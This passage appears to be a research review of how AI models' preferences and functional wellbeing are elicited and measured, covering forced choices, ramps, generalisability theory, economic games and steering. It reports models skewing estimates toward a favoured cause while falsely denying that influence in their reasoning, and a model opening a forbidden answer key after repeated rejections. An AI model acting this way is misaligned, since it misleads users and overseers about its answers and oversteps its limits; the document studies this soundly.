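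They also repeated the test on versions of OLMo-2-32B saved at different stages of its training. The positive–negative direction was already present after the initial training on text and hardly changed afterwards. It had little influence on choices at first, and most of the influence appeared when the developers trained the model on comparisons between better and worse answers. A probe fitted to the early version could have distinguished positive from negative passages well but been almost useless for predicting which zone the model would choose.

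## Whether elicited preferences show up in other behaviour

A preference that a model reveals when asked may have little influence on what else it does, as with the positive–negative direction in the early version of OLMo. Suppose the fine-tuned model picks debugging over every other task in a forced choice. If training changed its motivation, the change should also appear when nobody mentions preferences, such as in its advice, its refusals or the quality of its work. To check this, researchers measure preferences in one set of conversations and behaviour in another.

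### Advice, refusals and accuracy

*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested five frontier models from two unnamed providers. Each model compared 72 entities that a user might donate to, judging each of the 2,556 possible pairs five times. It also ranked 36 of the entities in a single answer. The rankings from the two methods correlated at 0.91 to 0.92.

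In new conversations, a user who had won $1,000 asked which of two entities to give it to. Other users asked for help with BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, and said that a correct answer would win $1,000 for a named entity. The researchers measured refusals by counting how many attempts, up to 100, each question took to get a usable answer.

The table shows how closely each behaviour followed the model's preferences. For refusals, a positive correlation means the model refused more often when it had ranked the entities lower.

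| Model | Donation advice | Refusals to advise | BoolQ accuracy | BoolQ refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.15 | Never refused |
| B | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.55 | Never refused |
| C | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| D | 0.98 | 0.66 | −0.24 | −0.54 |
| E | 0.98 | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.23 |

The advice and the elicited preferences are better seen as two measures of the same judgement than as effect and cause, because the preference question was which entity had "the most positive impact on the world". A user who asks where to send $1,000 is asking almost the same thing. When the user instead had $100,000 to divide among 36 entities, the amounts correlated with the preferences at 0.80 to 0.91, but the prompt included an instruction to give more to the more useful ones.

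Refusals are more informative, since nothing in the prompt suggested refusing more often for some entities than for others. However, a rule about controversial topics could also cause more refusals for low-ranked entities if those entities were more controversial. The stated reasons for refusing fit this explanation. In Models C, D and E, neutrality was the stated reason for 27% to 30% of refusals involving the lowest-ranked quarter of entities, compared with 1% to 2% of those involving the highest-ranked quarter.

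The correlations make the effect on accuracy look larger than it was. A rank correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, so even a tiny rise can produce a high correlation. Model C's correlation was 0.64, but its accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5%, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Model D tended to do slightly worse for entities it preferred, but this was statistically significant only in a second set of 3,270 questions. In that set, Models B and C again did better for entities they preferred.

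Slama and colleagues also tested the models on longer tasks that required tools: 53 from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 16 hacking challenges from Cybench. They used only each model's five most and five least preferred entities, which gave 2,650 runs per model on GAIA and 800 on Cybench. No model did significantly better for the entities it preferred.

The researchers warn that these tests could miss small effects. If the models solved 50% to 80% of the tasks and the runs were independent, the true gap would have to be about 4 to 5 percentage points on GAIA, or 8 to 10 on Cybench, for the tests to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They would almost certainly have missed an effect as small as the one on BoolQ, so the results don't show that preferences matter less in complex tasks than in simple ones.

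### Picking at random

Advice is supposed to favour one option, but in the Choosing Activities experiment, Betley and colleagues told models not to favour either. Each model first rated 100 leisure activities from 0 to 100. In separate conversations, a user whose friends couldn't agree on a plan offered two of the activities and asked the model to pick one completely at random, ignoring any preferences.

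GPT-5.5 favoured the activities it had rated highly: across 100 activities, the correlation between its ratings and how often it picked each one was 0.82. It was then given a tool that returned the current time to a millionth of a second, which it could have used to choose at random. It used the tool every time, but the correlation only fell to 0.53. With a tool that flipped a coin, the correlation fell to 0.14.

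Choosing by the clock left room for bias because the models often decided which option the time stood for after seeing it. Claude Opus 4.7 had rated climbing Mount Baldy at 73 and bottle service at a nightclub at 20.5. In one run, the time was an even number, and the model decided that even meant the mountain. In another run, the same rule would have sent the group to the nightclub, but the model used a different rule and picked the mountain again. A coin leaves less freedom because heads naturally stands for the first option.

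Every model tested showed some bias except Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at their highest reasoning setting. As with the Bitcoin payments, the models may have been favouring what they thought was best for the user. Their own preferences usually explained their picks better than their ratings of the user's welfare did, but the two measures are too similar to rule out that explanation.

### Estimates that drift towards a good cause

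In the Donation Bet, the user asks the model not for a choice but for an estimate of something hard to check, such as the total number of black spots on the world's giraffes. The user also mentions a bet with a friend, under which the two of them will donate to a good cause if the estimate is above a threshold and to a bad one otherwise. A second prompt is identical except that the good cause benefits from a low estimate.

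Nobody needs to know the true number of spots for this paired-prompt design to work. An honest estimate shouldn't depend on which side helps the good cause, so a consistent difference between the two prompts shows that the donation influenced the answer. The threshold is the model's own median estimate when the prompt doesn't mention a bet, so an unbiased model should land on the good side about half the time. The measure is

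bias = 2 × (share of estimates on the good side − 0.5)

Averaging over the two prompts cancels out any general tendency to give high or low numbers. Across nine questions, the bias was about 0.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, meaning about 90% of their estimates helped the good cause. GPT-5.6 had the lowest bias of the frontier models, at 0.16, with 58% of its estimates helping the good cause.

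In one run, an estimate from Opus 4.6 would help the good cause only if it was below 40 million. According to the summary of the model's reasoning, its estimate started at 54 million, then moved to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million. The reasoning described 48 million, when it reached that figure, as the model's honest answer regardless of how the user framed the question.

A model could produce this bias without writing down a number it thought was wrong, by revising estimates that fall on the bad side and stopping once one falls on the good side. If each estimate had an even chance of landing on either side, a model that made up to three attempts would end on the good side 87.5% of the time. Betley and colleagues did find that models tend to reason for longer when their first estimate is on the bad side.

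The researchers could not tell whether the bet influenced any particular run, since an unbiased estimate also has an even chance of helping the good cause. But they could calculate a minimum number of false denials across many runs. Suppose 90 of 100 estimates land on the good side, which is a bias of 0.8. If influenced runs always land there and the others split evenly, the bet influenced 80 runs. Now suppose that in 60 of the 90 the model's reasoning says the bet had no effect. The other 30 can include at most 30 of the 80 influenced runs, so at least 50 of the denials must be false.

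By this method, false denials accounted for much of the bias in Claude models, while Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often admitted that they were aiming for the good side. Developers usually publish only summaries of a model's reasoning, but the researchers also examined the full reasoning of Opus 4.8. The model almost never acknowledged the influence there, and the summaries made it look more candid than it was.

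These denials undermine a model's reports of what caused its answer, but not its ratings of what it likes. In Choosing Activities, ratings from separate conversations predicted the models' picks, even though the models mostly presented those picks as random. An experimenter who wants to know whether a liking for debugging affects a model's time estimates should therefore vary whether a low estimate would get the model a debugging task, and ignore its assurances that the estimate is impartial.

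The Donation Bet is weaker evidence about elicited preferences, because the researchers inferred the models' values from the bias itself. The bias was also at or near its highest when the only stake was whether the user and their friend had to run 200 metres naked, so some of it may come from a tendency to please or protect the user. Running the bet with pairs of charities that the model had already ranked would test elicited preferences more directly.

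### What models do with free time

Experimenters can also observe a model without giving it a question or a set of options. Wang and colleagues told 20 models that they had free time and could write about anything, and collected 20 essays from each. Another model labelled 84% of the essays "contemplative", and the most common topics were memory and attention.

The researchers then tested whether this writing matched the models' forced choices. They used a language model to write 20 questions that would naturally lead to answers like the free essays, and paired them with 180 questions people had asked on Quora. Nearly every model favoured the questions based on the essays over the other nine types.

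This is a rare case of unprompted behaviour predicting a forced choice, but the writing style of the questions may explain part of the result. A language model wrote one set of questions and people wrote the other, and models in the same study preferred well-written questions. A fairer comparison would use the same method to write questions that lead to ordinary answers, such as help with a broken computer.

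What a model does with free time also depends on the tools and files available. When the researchers gave the models a command line and web access, the models behaved much less alike. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. A debugging model might therefore never write an essay about bugs but still start fixing them when given free time in a folder of faulty code.

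### From one-shot choices to games

In most of these experiments, the model has few other goals that conflict with the preference. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested whether preferences carry over to situations in which several goals conflict. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B a set of 15 one-shot tests, most adapted from behavioural economics, such as dividing money with another person.

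The models then played three games, each lasting one to five rounds, with a partner that followed a rule stated in the prompt. In the public goods game, each player gets ten tokens per round and decides how many to contribute. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players combined, and it helps or harms the environment. The other two games involve preventing a shared loss and managing a resource that can run out.

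The researchers fitted the same kind of utility to the tests and to each game:

U = m[(1 − a)X + aY] − q|X − Y| + eE

X is the model's earnings, Y is its partner's, and E is the effect on the environment. The coefficients m, q and e measure how much weight the model gives to money, inequality and the environment. Its altruism, a, ranges from 0 (only its own earnings count) to 1 (only its partner's count). The formula leaves out a scaling constant.

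In the one-shot tests, all three models had an altruism of about 0.5, meaning they valued a token for their partner as much as one for themselves. In the games, their altruism was close to zero. If a contributed token returns 0.4 to the model and gives 0.8 to its partner, the model loses 0.6 by contributing. Considering only the money, an altruism of 0.5 makes contributing worthwhile, because 0.5 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.1. With an altruism of 0, contributing is a loss of 0.6. The weight on the environment also fell, to nearly zero for all three models in the resource game.

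Poor planning could make a generous player look selfish, so Abels and colleagues also checked the final rounds, where there is nothing left to plan for. In every game, all three models still earned more for themselves than their one-shot preferences predicted. Preferences fitted to one game predicted choices in the others better than the one-shot preferences did.

The wording may explain some of the gap. The researchers described each game in only one way, and talk of rounds and payoffs may lead a model to play for points. Some of the environmental tests also involved real measures, such as cancelling emission permits, while the games used abstract environmental units. Rewriting the one-shot choices in the games' language would show how much the wording matters.

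### Why preferences affect some behaviour and not other behaviour

The simplest explanation is that an elicited preference predicts behaviour that closely resembles the question used to elicit it. This fits the donation advice, which nearly repeats the preference question, and the games, which do not resemble the one-shot tests. It fits the Donation Bet less well, because estimating how many spots giraffes have is very different from choosing between causes.

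Another possibility is that preferences can't improve performance because models already do their best. On BoolQ, Model C had only about 11 percentage points left to gain. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post on the experiments behind *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, reports that urging models to try as hard as they could didn't raise their scores on three standard tests of science, maths and coding. But limited room for improvement doesn't explain why models didn't do much worse for entities they ranked low.

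*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests this explanation with tasks on which models can do better: essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. In the prompt's scenario, if the model's entry won a competition, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top or the bottom third of the model's own preferences. Three AI judges, who couldn't see the outcome, compared the two entries. The table shows how often the first version won, averaged over seven models and excluding ties.

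| Comparison | First version judged better |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make maximum effort or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the first row runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the data are consistent with only a small average effect. The models wrote better when told to make more effort, so a lack of room to improve can't explain this result, although it may explain part of the BoolQ result. Models also did no better when the difference in utility between the outcomes was larger, or when they could reason before writing an essay.

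A reader of the post suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes did affect quality in the same kind of prompt, and that the models' reasoning rarely showed suspicion.

Slama and colleagues suggest that training may protect the quality of a model's work, because developers strongly reward models for being helpful whoever benefits. This protection has limits, since models write worse entries when the outcome is harmful. However, the worse entries for a bioweapons project may result from the same training that makes models refuse such requests. Slama and colleagues also suggest that the preferences may be shallow associations, which are enough to rank entities but not to drive behaviour.

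The existing data can't distinguish between these two explanations, since both predict stable rankings and nearly constant performance. Repeating the writing experiment on versions of one model saved at different stages of training could help to distinguish them. If preferred outcomes improved the early versions' writing but not the final version's, training probably suppressed the effect. If they never improved it, the preferences were probably too shallow to affect performance.

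The amount of freedom a task leaves also seems to matter. With the same activities throughout, GPT-5.5's ratings predicted its picks less well as the tools left it less room to interpret the result. But freedom alone can't be enough for preferences to show up, because an essay also leaves plenty of it. One difference is that a giraffe estimate directly decides which cause gets the money, whereas a better essay only improves the chance of winning. Researchers could test whether this matters by changing the Donation Bet so that the good cause gets the money only if the estimate is close to the true value. This difference wouldn't explain the games, where the model's actions directly affect its partner's earnings but the generosity it showed in the one-shot tests still mostly disappears.

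## The same preferences measured with several instruments

Models that were generous in one-shot choices turned selfish in Abels and colleagues' games, but the games introduced a partner and new goals as well as a new instrument. Comparisons between published studies have the same problem. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have coherent preferences, while Mikaelson and colleagues found them in only 10.4% of their combinations, but the two teams used different models, outcomes and questions. Hung kept the models and outcomes the same and changed only the instrument.

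### Fifteen outcomes and five instruments

Hung's 15 outcomes all concern an AI system's own situation. They include shutdown, deletion of the model's weights, human oversight, memory across conversations, criticism and repetitive work. Eight models were tested on every outcome with five instruments, five times each, for a total of 11,400 answers.

| Instrument | What the model does | Score |
|---|---|---|
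| Forced choice | Picks one of two described states | Utility |
| Self-prediction | Predicts which of two states it is about to pick | Utility |
| Numerical ramp | Collects points or gives them up as a consequence, graded in numbers, gets stronger | Switch point |
| Verbal ramp | Does the same with the levels in words | Switch point |
| Exchange rate | States how much of one outcome it would trade for another | Logarithm of the rate |

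The forced choice repeats Mazeika and colleagues' prompt word for word, and the numerical ramp repeats Mikaelson and colleagues' prompt. The verbal ramp follows Keeling and colleagues.

These scores have different units, so Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A rescaled score shows how an outcome compares with the other 14 for that model. It can't show whether the model is averse to any of them, because a model averse to all 15 could have the same rescaled scores as a model averse to none.

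### Dividing up the variance

Hung analysed the scores with generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972. The theory treats a measurement as one sample from all the measurements a researcher could have made. Researchers use it to estimate how much each feature of the measurement contributes to the differences between scores. A high score for free time from one model on one instrument could have five reasons, and the table shows how much of the variance Hung attributed to each.

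| Reason for a high score | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| All models rank the outcome high on all instruments | 0.1883 | 17.9% |
| All models rank it high on this instrument | 0.3124 | 29.7% |
| This model ranks it unusually high on all instruments | 0.0279 | 2.7% |
| This model ranks it unusually high on this instrument | 0.1963 | 18.6% |
| Chance variation between repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% |

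The third and fourth rows contain what is specific to a model. The instrument's share of that is

0.1963 ÷ (0.0279 + 0.1963) ≈ 0.876

so 87.6% of the variance specific to a model changed with the instrument. Noisy estimates would produce some figure above zero even if the instruments were interchangeable. To find out how large it would be, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had a single ranking that determined its answers on all five instruments. The share averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%. In the real data, it stayed between 78% and 93% when Hung left out any one instrument or any one model.

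It would be a mistake to conclude that 87.6% of a model's preferences come from the instrument. The calculation ignores everything the models have in common, which is the first two rows of the table. If we only want to know how one model ranks the outcomes, and not how it differs from other models, then the first row is also genuine preference and the second is also an effect of the instrument. The instrument's share becomes

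(0.3124 + 0.1963) ÷ (0.1883 + 0.0279 + 0.3124 + 0.1963) ≈ 0.70

which is lower but still large.

For an intervention study, 87.6% is the more relevant of the two figures, because we can treat the debugging model before and after training as two models. If the experimenter uses the same instrument both times and subtracts one result from the other, whatever the two versions share cancels out. The remaining difference includes both changes that appear on every instrument and changes that appear on only one. However, training aimed at a particular preference might change it far more than ordinary models differ from one another, and a bigger change might show up more consistently across instruments.

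### More instruments or more repeats

The generalisability coefficient is the proportion of variance in a model's measured profile that a fresh set of instruments and repeats would reproduce. With k instruments and r repeats of each, it is

G = 0.0279 ÷ (0.0279 + 0.1963/k + 0.3279/(k × r))

For Hung's design, with five instruments and five repeats, this gives

0.0279 ÷ (0.0279 + 0.1963/5 + 0.3279/25) ≈ 0.35

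and for one instrument used once it gives

0.0279 ÷ (0.0279 + 0.1963 + 0.3279) ≈ 0.05

The usual standard for a measurement that informs a decision about an individual case is 0.80.

More repeats reduce only the last term in the formula, chance variation, while more instruments reduce the last two terms. We can see the difference by imagining an experimenter who can collect at most 25 scores for each outcome.

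| Instruments | Repeats of each | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.35 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.57 |

Chance variation averages out equally well in all three rows. But repeating a single instrument can never get past 0.12, because every repeat has the same quirks.

Hung estimates that reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments, each repeated five times, assuming that new instruments would differ from one another about as much as the existing five do. If the 38 were all rewordings of a forced choice, their results would agree closely, but we would still learn little about the ramps. A few well-designed instruments might do better than 38 like the existing five.

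### Which instruments agree

Hung also averaged each instrument's results over all eight models and correlated the averages across the 15 outcomes. Instruments from the same family agreed, with correlations of 0.99 between forced choice and self-prediction and 0.86 between the two ramps. But forced choice correlated with the numerical ramp at only 0.01 and with the verbal ramp at −0.29.

The 0.99 figure for forced choice and self-prediction is weak evidence that models know their own preferences. To predict which of two states it will pick, a model has to read the same two descriptions and name one, so it may just be making the choice again. Hung suggests treating the two measures as one instrument, so a rise in both after training would count as a single result.

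The low correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 15 outcomes. The approximate 95% interval around 0.01 runs from −0.50 to 0.52, so forced choice and the numerical ramp could agree moderately well. The negative correlation may also result from an error. Keeling and colleagues' wording covered only unpleasant outcomes, so Hung had to write new wording for the pleasant ones. If the scale in that new wording was reversed by mistake, the verbal ramp would appear to disagree with every other measure, and both negative correlations in the study involve that ramp.

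Forced choices and ramps can also disagree when both work as designed, because a ramp's result depends partly on how firmly the model follows the instruction to collect points. A very obedient model could rank human oversight last in every forced choice and still never give up a point to avoid it. The correlation between the two doesn't show which measures motivation better.

### Human oversight and weight deletion

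Some outcomes held up much better than others when Hung analysed each one separately.

| Outcome | Variance between models on all instruments | Variance between models on particular instruments | Chance variation | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 0.154 | 0.047 | 0.223 | 0.894 |
| Criticism | 0.048 | 0.023 | 0.240 | 0.769 |
| Successor's properties | 0.155 | 0.195 | 0.346 | 0.746 |
| Memory across conversations | 0.000 | 0.188 | 0.306 | 0.000 |
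| Weight deletion | 0.000 | 0.683 | 0.490 | 0.000 |

The models differed a lot in where they ranked human oversight, and the differences were similar on every instrument. Dividing the two sources of error by 5 and 25, as before, gives 0.154 ÷ (0.154 + 0.0094 + 0.0089) ≈ 0.89. Some models reliably rank oversight higher than others do, though this doesn't mean that they like it. Perhaps developers train their models to take different positions on oversight, but that can't be tested with Hung's data.

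The models differed even more over weight deletion, but which model ranked it higher changed between instruments. The verbal ramp may be partly responsible, because it grades consequences by intensity. That makes little sense for a consequence that varies in probability, as deletion did in Mikaelson and colleagues' version. Hung identified four outcomes that vary in probability, delay, duration or number instead of intensity. Leaving out all four lowered the headline figure from 87.6% to 77.7%.

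A coefficient of zero can also occur when all the models share a preference. If every model had ranked memory near the top on every instrument, the coefficient would have been zero despite perfect agreement between the instruments, because there would have been no differences between models to reproduce. The coefficient of 0.188 for memory shows that the agreement wasn't perfect, but Hung is right not to conclude that models are indifferent to memory or weight deletion.

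These results matter outside research because Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of its retired models and to interviewing each model before it retires. Part of the interview is about successor models, a topic on which Hung's instruments gave fairly consistent results. The instruments could not establish how models differ in their preferences about having their weights deleted.

### The models and instruments left out

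The variance analysis needs a score in every cell, so it covers only five of the eight models: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It excludes Claude Opus 4.8 partly because all that model's scored answers to the exchange-rate questions were exactly zero, leaving no ranking to analyse.

The remaining five models have much the same profiles, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95 when averaged over instruments. If models hardly differ, there is little model-specific preference to measure, and even modest inconsistencies between instruments will account for most of the remaining variance. Claude's profile correlates with the other five at only 0.13 to 0.54. Some of that difference may come from its missing answers, but a more varied group of models could well have produced a lower figure than 87.6%.

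Hung kept Gemini in the analysis although 96% of its exchange-rate answers were zero. Rescaling these answers to a standard deviation of 1 makes the few nonzero ones look like a ranking, which then looks like disagreement between instruments. This can't explain the main result, because the instrument's share stayed above 81% whichever instrument Hung removed.

A more serious limitation is that every instrument measured preferences about outcomes that would never happen. Hung had planned a behavioural task in which one option carried a real penalty or reward, and a self-report questionnaire, but neither was ready in time. The study therefore doesn't show whether a model's forced choices agree with its behaviour or with its self-reported motivation.

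### Closer agreement in larger models

The Center for AI Safety study *AI Wellbeing* supports a more optimistic view. It examines functional wellbeing, which is behaviour that resembles the signs of good or bad welfare in sentient beings. *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), a guide to the study, lists three measures: experienced utility, decision utility and self-reported ratings. The researchers fitted utilities to choices between pairs of experiences, such as helping a user write a medical school acceptance letter and helping a user invent an insurance claim.

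The correlations between the three measures rise with model size. Larger models are also more likely to use a tool to end conversations that have strongly negative utility. The researchers conclude that the measures reflect an increasingly coherent property of the models. The study covers 56 models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *New Research on AI Wellbeing*, so it is much more likely than Hung's to detect a trend with size.

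Less noise in larger models could produce the same trend. Small models often choose by position, so their choices are probably less reliable. If two measures would correlate at 0.8 without any noise, and each has a reliability of 0.5, the expected correlation is 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4. Raising both reliabilities to 0.9 raises the expected correlation to 0.72, even though the relation between the underlying quantities hasn't changed. If this explanation is right, the measures work better on larger models, but the trend is weaker evidence that larger models have more coherent preferences.

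The range of scores may also matter. Larger models generally have lower functional wellbeing than smaller ones in the same family. If a small model rates nearly every conversation as pleasant, its ratings will bunch near the top of the scale, which tends to weaken their correlation with other measures.

Larger models may also know more about which experiences people consider pleasant. A model could use that knowledge to answer consistently, whether asked for a rating or a choice. According to *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Welfare Is Bullshit* that the same optimisation process produces both a model and the indicators of its welfare, so ordinary development decisions can create or suppress the evidence. If so, agreement between two indicators might only show that developers had trained both.

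Agreement can be poor in small models. *Don't Ask* (2026) compared wellbeing ratings from 0 to 9 with probe readings taken before the question in eight models, including one-billion-parameter versions of Llama and Gemma. Over ten turns of conversation, the ratings rose by an average of 0.70 points, while the probe readings fell by 0.63 standard deviations. Once the researchers removed this drift, the two measures were only weakly associated.

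### Changing one measure and watching the others

*AI Wellbeing* also tests whether the measures change together when the intervention is an input called a euphoric. To make the image version, the researchers started from random noise and adjusted the pixels over 500 steps to raise a model's preference for the image in forced choices. In Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, the preference score rose from about −2 to about 4.5.

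*AI “Euphorics” Experiments* optimised only the forced choices, but the model's self-ratings also rose from 5.3 to 6.5 out of 7, and the sentiment of its writing became more positive by 0.48. The paper takes this as evidence of a shared underlying construct.

This result is better evidence than a correlation, because changing the image changed all three measures. But the construct they share may not be motivation. People see only noise in these images, whereas the models describe kittens, pandas and smiling faces. A model that perceives a kitten may rate the image highly and describe it cheerfully without being inclined to seek it out.

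Another experiment addresses this doubt by giving the model four options that looked alike, each leading to a different pool of images: euphoric, pleasant natural, unpleasant natural or dysphoric (optimised to be disliked). The model had to learn by trial and error which was which. Choosing at random would have led to the euphoric images 25% of the time, but over 100 rounds three Qwen models chose them 61%, 78% and 82% of the time. So the images influence what these models pursue. But this result is still close to the preference between images that the researchers optimised for, and the models didn't have to give anything up to see the images they preferred, so the experiment doesn't measure how strong the preference is.

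The euphoric images also ranked above at least 97% of the text descriptions, and above "cancer is cured". By comparison, a rise of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale looks modest. The high ranking could mean that the models have a very strong preference for the images, or that forced choice stops working on such strange inputs, since an optimiser that raises a score will exploit any errors in how the score works.

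*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* used a more ordinary intervention and more varied measures. The researchers repeatedly rejected Gemma 3 27B's answers, then compared it with the same model after similar conversations without the rejections. A judge model rated Gemma's frustration from 0 to 10, and rejection raised the rating by 4.25 points on everyday requests and by 2.75 on impossible puzzles. Activation probe readings and answers to a self-report questionnaire also shifted towards distress.

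The measures all changed in the same direction, but the treatment with the largest effect depended on the measure. The judge and the frustration probe gave their highest readings for rejected everyday requests. Self-reported negative feeling was highest when a simulated user belittled the model and kept changing the goal, and the desperation probe peaked when a user was in crisis. A neutral question at the end brought judged frustration back to nearly zero, but self-reported negative feeling stayed raised.

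The measures also differed in how well they predicted behaviour. After seven rejections, Gemma took 65% of its opportunities to misbehave, for instance by opening a forbidden answer key, compared with 49% after seven neutral replies. The two probes still predicted this misbehaviour when the researchers adjusted for the number of rejections, but the judge's frustration rating did not.

The researchers reply to Xiao and colleagues that if developers can train away one sign of a state without changing the rest of the model's behaviour, there was little reason to talk of a state in the first place. If everything changes together, the training has changed the state itself. To test which had happened in Gemma, the researchers fine-tuned it in ways that reduced its frustration, then had each version continue conversations that the original model had written, so that the calmer versions would not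 be influenced by their own calmer words. These versions still had lower probe readings and misbehaved less. But most of them also misbehaved less after neutral conversations, so much of the change was not specific to rejection.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Hung's result and the one in *AI Wellbeing* could both be true of the same models, because the studies measure agreement differently. *AI Wellbeing* correlates measures across experiences, and models share many likes and dislikes. Suppose two models both favour debugging over writing spam on every instrument, but the first likes debugging slightly more than the second in its ratings and slightly less in its choices. The instruments then agree well within each model but rank the two models in opposite orders. Hung's 87.6% describes this disagreement over how models differ.

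Hung's figures exclude the shared preferences, and adding them back makes the comparison fairer. If the instrument accounts for 70% of the variance within a model after chance variation is removed, two of his instruments should correlate at about 0.30 on average. That is still poor agreement, so the choice of statistic explains only part of the contrast.

The difference between the outcomes may explain more. *AI Wellbeing* mostly asks about the kinds of conversations and tasks that models encounter constantly, from coding to attempted jailbreaks. Hung asks about outcomes such as running as parallel copies or losing memory between conversations, and a model may have no settled preference about these. Human oversight is an exception among his outcomes, and the instruments gave consistent results for it.

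The instruments differ as well. The ratings and choices in *AI Wellbeing* are all more or less direct judgements of which experience is better. Hung's forced choice and self-prediction are also similar to each other, and their results agreed almost perfectly. His low correlations come from comparing forced choices with ramps, which *AI Wellbeing* doesn't do. Tagliabue and Dung compared stated preferences with behaviour under costs and rewards, and the two agreed well only in some models and conditions.

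Model size is the least likely explanation. The five models in Hung's main analysis are all large and recent, so if size alone brought instruments into agreement, his instruments should have agreed better than they did.

Researchers could separate these explanations by testing small and large models from one family with Hung's instruments and self-ratings, and by including everyday tasks such as debugging among the outcomes. If forced choices and ramps gave consistent results for debugging but not for weight deletion, the unfamiliar outcomes would be the main problem. If the results were inconsistent for both, even in the largest models, the ramps and forced choices would probably be measuring different things.

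## Choosing measures for an intervention experiment

If forced choices and ramps measure different things, an experimenter who uses only one of them may miss a real change in motivation, or find a change that appears on no other measure. The right measures depend partly on the intervention, because prompts, steering and training each distort particular measures. The best measures to rely on are those that the intervention affects least directly.

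### Prompts that models obey or misapply

A model may simply follow a prompt as an instruction. Even the futility prefix's remark about effort could have this effect, and a prompt such as "you love debugging" nearly specifies both the rating and the choice. It doesn't specify how many lists to alphabetise in return for a bug to fix, so the break point is a better outcome measure for that prompt.

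Models also follow instructions about preferences imperfectly. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues told models how heavily to weigh a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferred decision. They then inferred from the models' diagnoses which costs the models were acting on. The paper calls this steering, although it used only prompts. For each ratio of costs, progress towards the target was

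progress = log(new ratio ÷ old ratio) ÷ log(target ratio ÷ old ratio)

Suppose a model treats a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm and is then prompted to treat it as eight times as bad. If the inferred ratio moves to four, progress is 0.5. A value above 1 means the model overshot, and a negative value means it moved in the wrong direction.

The ratios usually moved towards the target, but many fell short or overshot. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning and in 25% with minimal reasoning. So an experimenter studying the effects of a preference set by a prompt should first check that the model adopted it.

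A prompt can also have unintended effects. When the researchers gave models the true probability of illness, they expected to correct the models' beliefs without changing their preferences. Predictions based on that assumption correlated with the actual benefit at −0.26. When the researchers let the inferred costs change as well, the correlation was 0.75. Some of that improvement comes from fitting the new costs to the same decisions whose benefit they were predicting. Still, the models deferred less often once they had a probability, which suggests that the prompt changed how they weighed the options.

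### Reframing, personas and steering in the same game

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve working paper, compared three ways of changing the same choices in a version of the dictator game. In this version, a player offers someone a share of a pot of money and keeps everything if the other person refuses, so a player who cares only about money should offer nothing. Most of the models offered close to half.

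Reframing the game had large effects. Mistral Small 3.1 offered about 1% of the pot when it advised the player and about 44% when it took the player's role. When the researchers disguised the game as a currency trade, offers generally moved towards zero. The models' written reasoning suggests that this happened partly because the disguised game no longer reminded them of academic research on sharing. But a lower offer in the disguised game doesn't show that the model had come to care less about fairness, because giving a stranger half of a pot is generous, while selling currency at half price looks like a mistake.

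For steering, the researchers used the difference in activations between prompts describing a "rationally optimizing" agent and a "fair and equitable" one. When they took this direction from the currency version and applied it to the original game, it moved offers towards zero or half, depending on its sign. Since the direction came from a differently worded game, it must have affected more than the response to one prompt.

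Personas worked less reliably than steering. The researchers gave the models 60 fictional identities, such as a 54-year-old secretary. The choice of persona explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers but no more than 6% in any other model's. This comparison is biased towards steering, because the steering prompts mentioned fairness and self-interest directly, while the personas mostly described people's backgrounds. A persona described as selfish might have worked just as well.

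Steering was also less reliable in a second task, where the model had to accept a wage or wait for a better one. Cook and colleagues inferred from these decisions how much the model valued future income. Steering could change this estimate over a wide range in Phi 4 but had no effect in Gemma 3, which had responded to steering in the dictator game. A steering method that works on one measure may therefore not work on another.

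### Steering damage and hidden effects of training

Strong steering can stop a model from working properly. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) found in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* that Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and steering strength. In a motivation study, an empty response could be mistaken for a refusal or very low effort. Activation readouts have a different problem, because steering along a probe's direction automatically raises the probe's score.

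The random-direction control is also needed when steering has a small effect. In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, steering Gemma 3 27B towards desperation lowered its rate of misbehaviour by 4.0 percentage points, but steering it in a random direction lowered the rate by 4.2 points. Without the control, the first result would have looked like a small calming effect of desperation.

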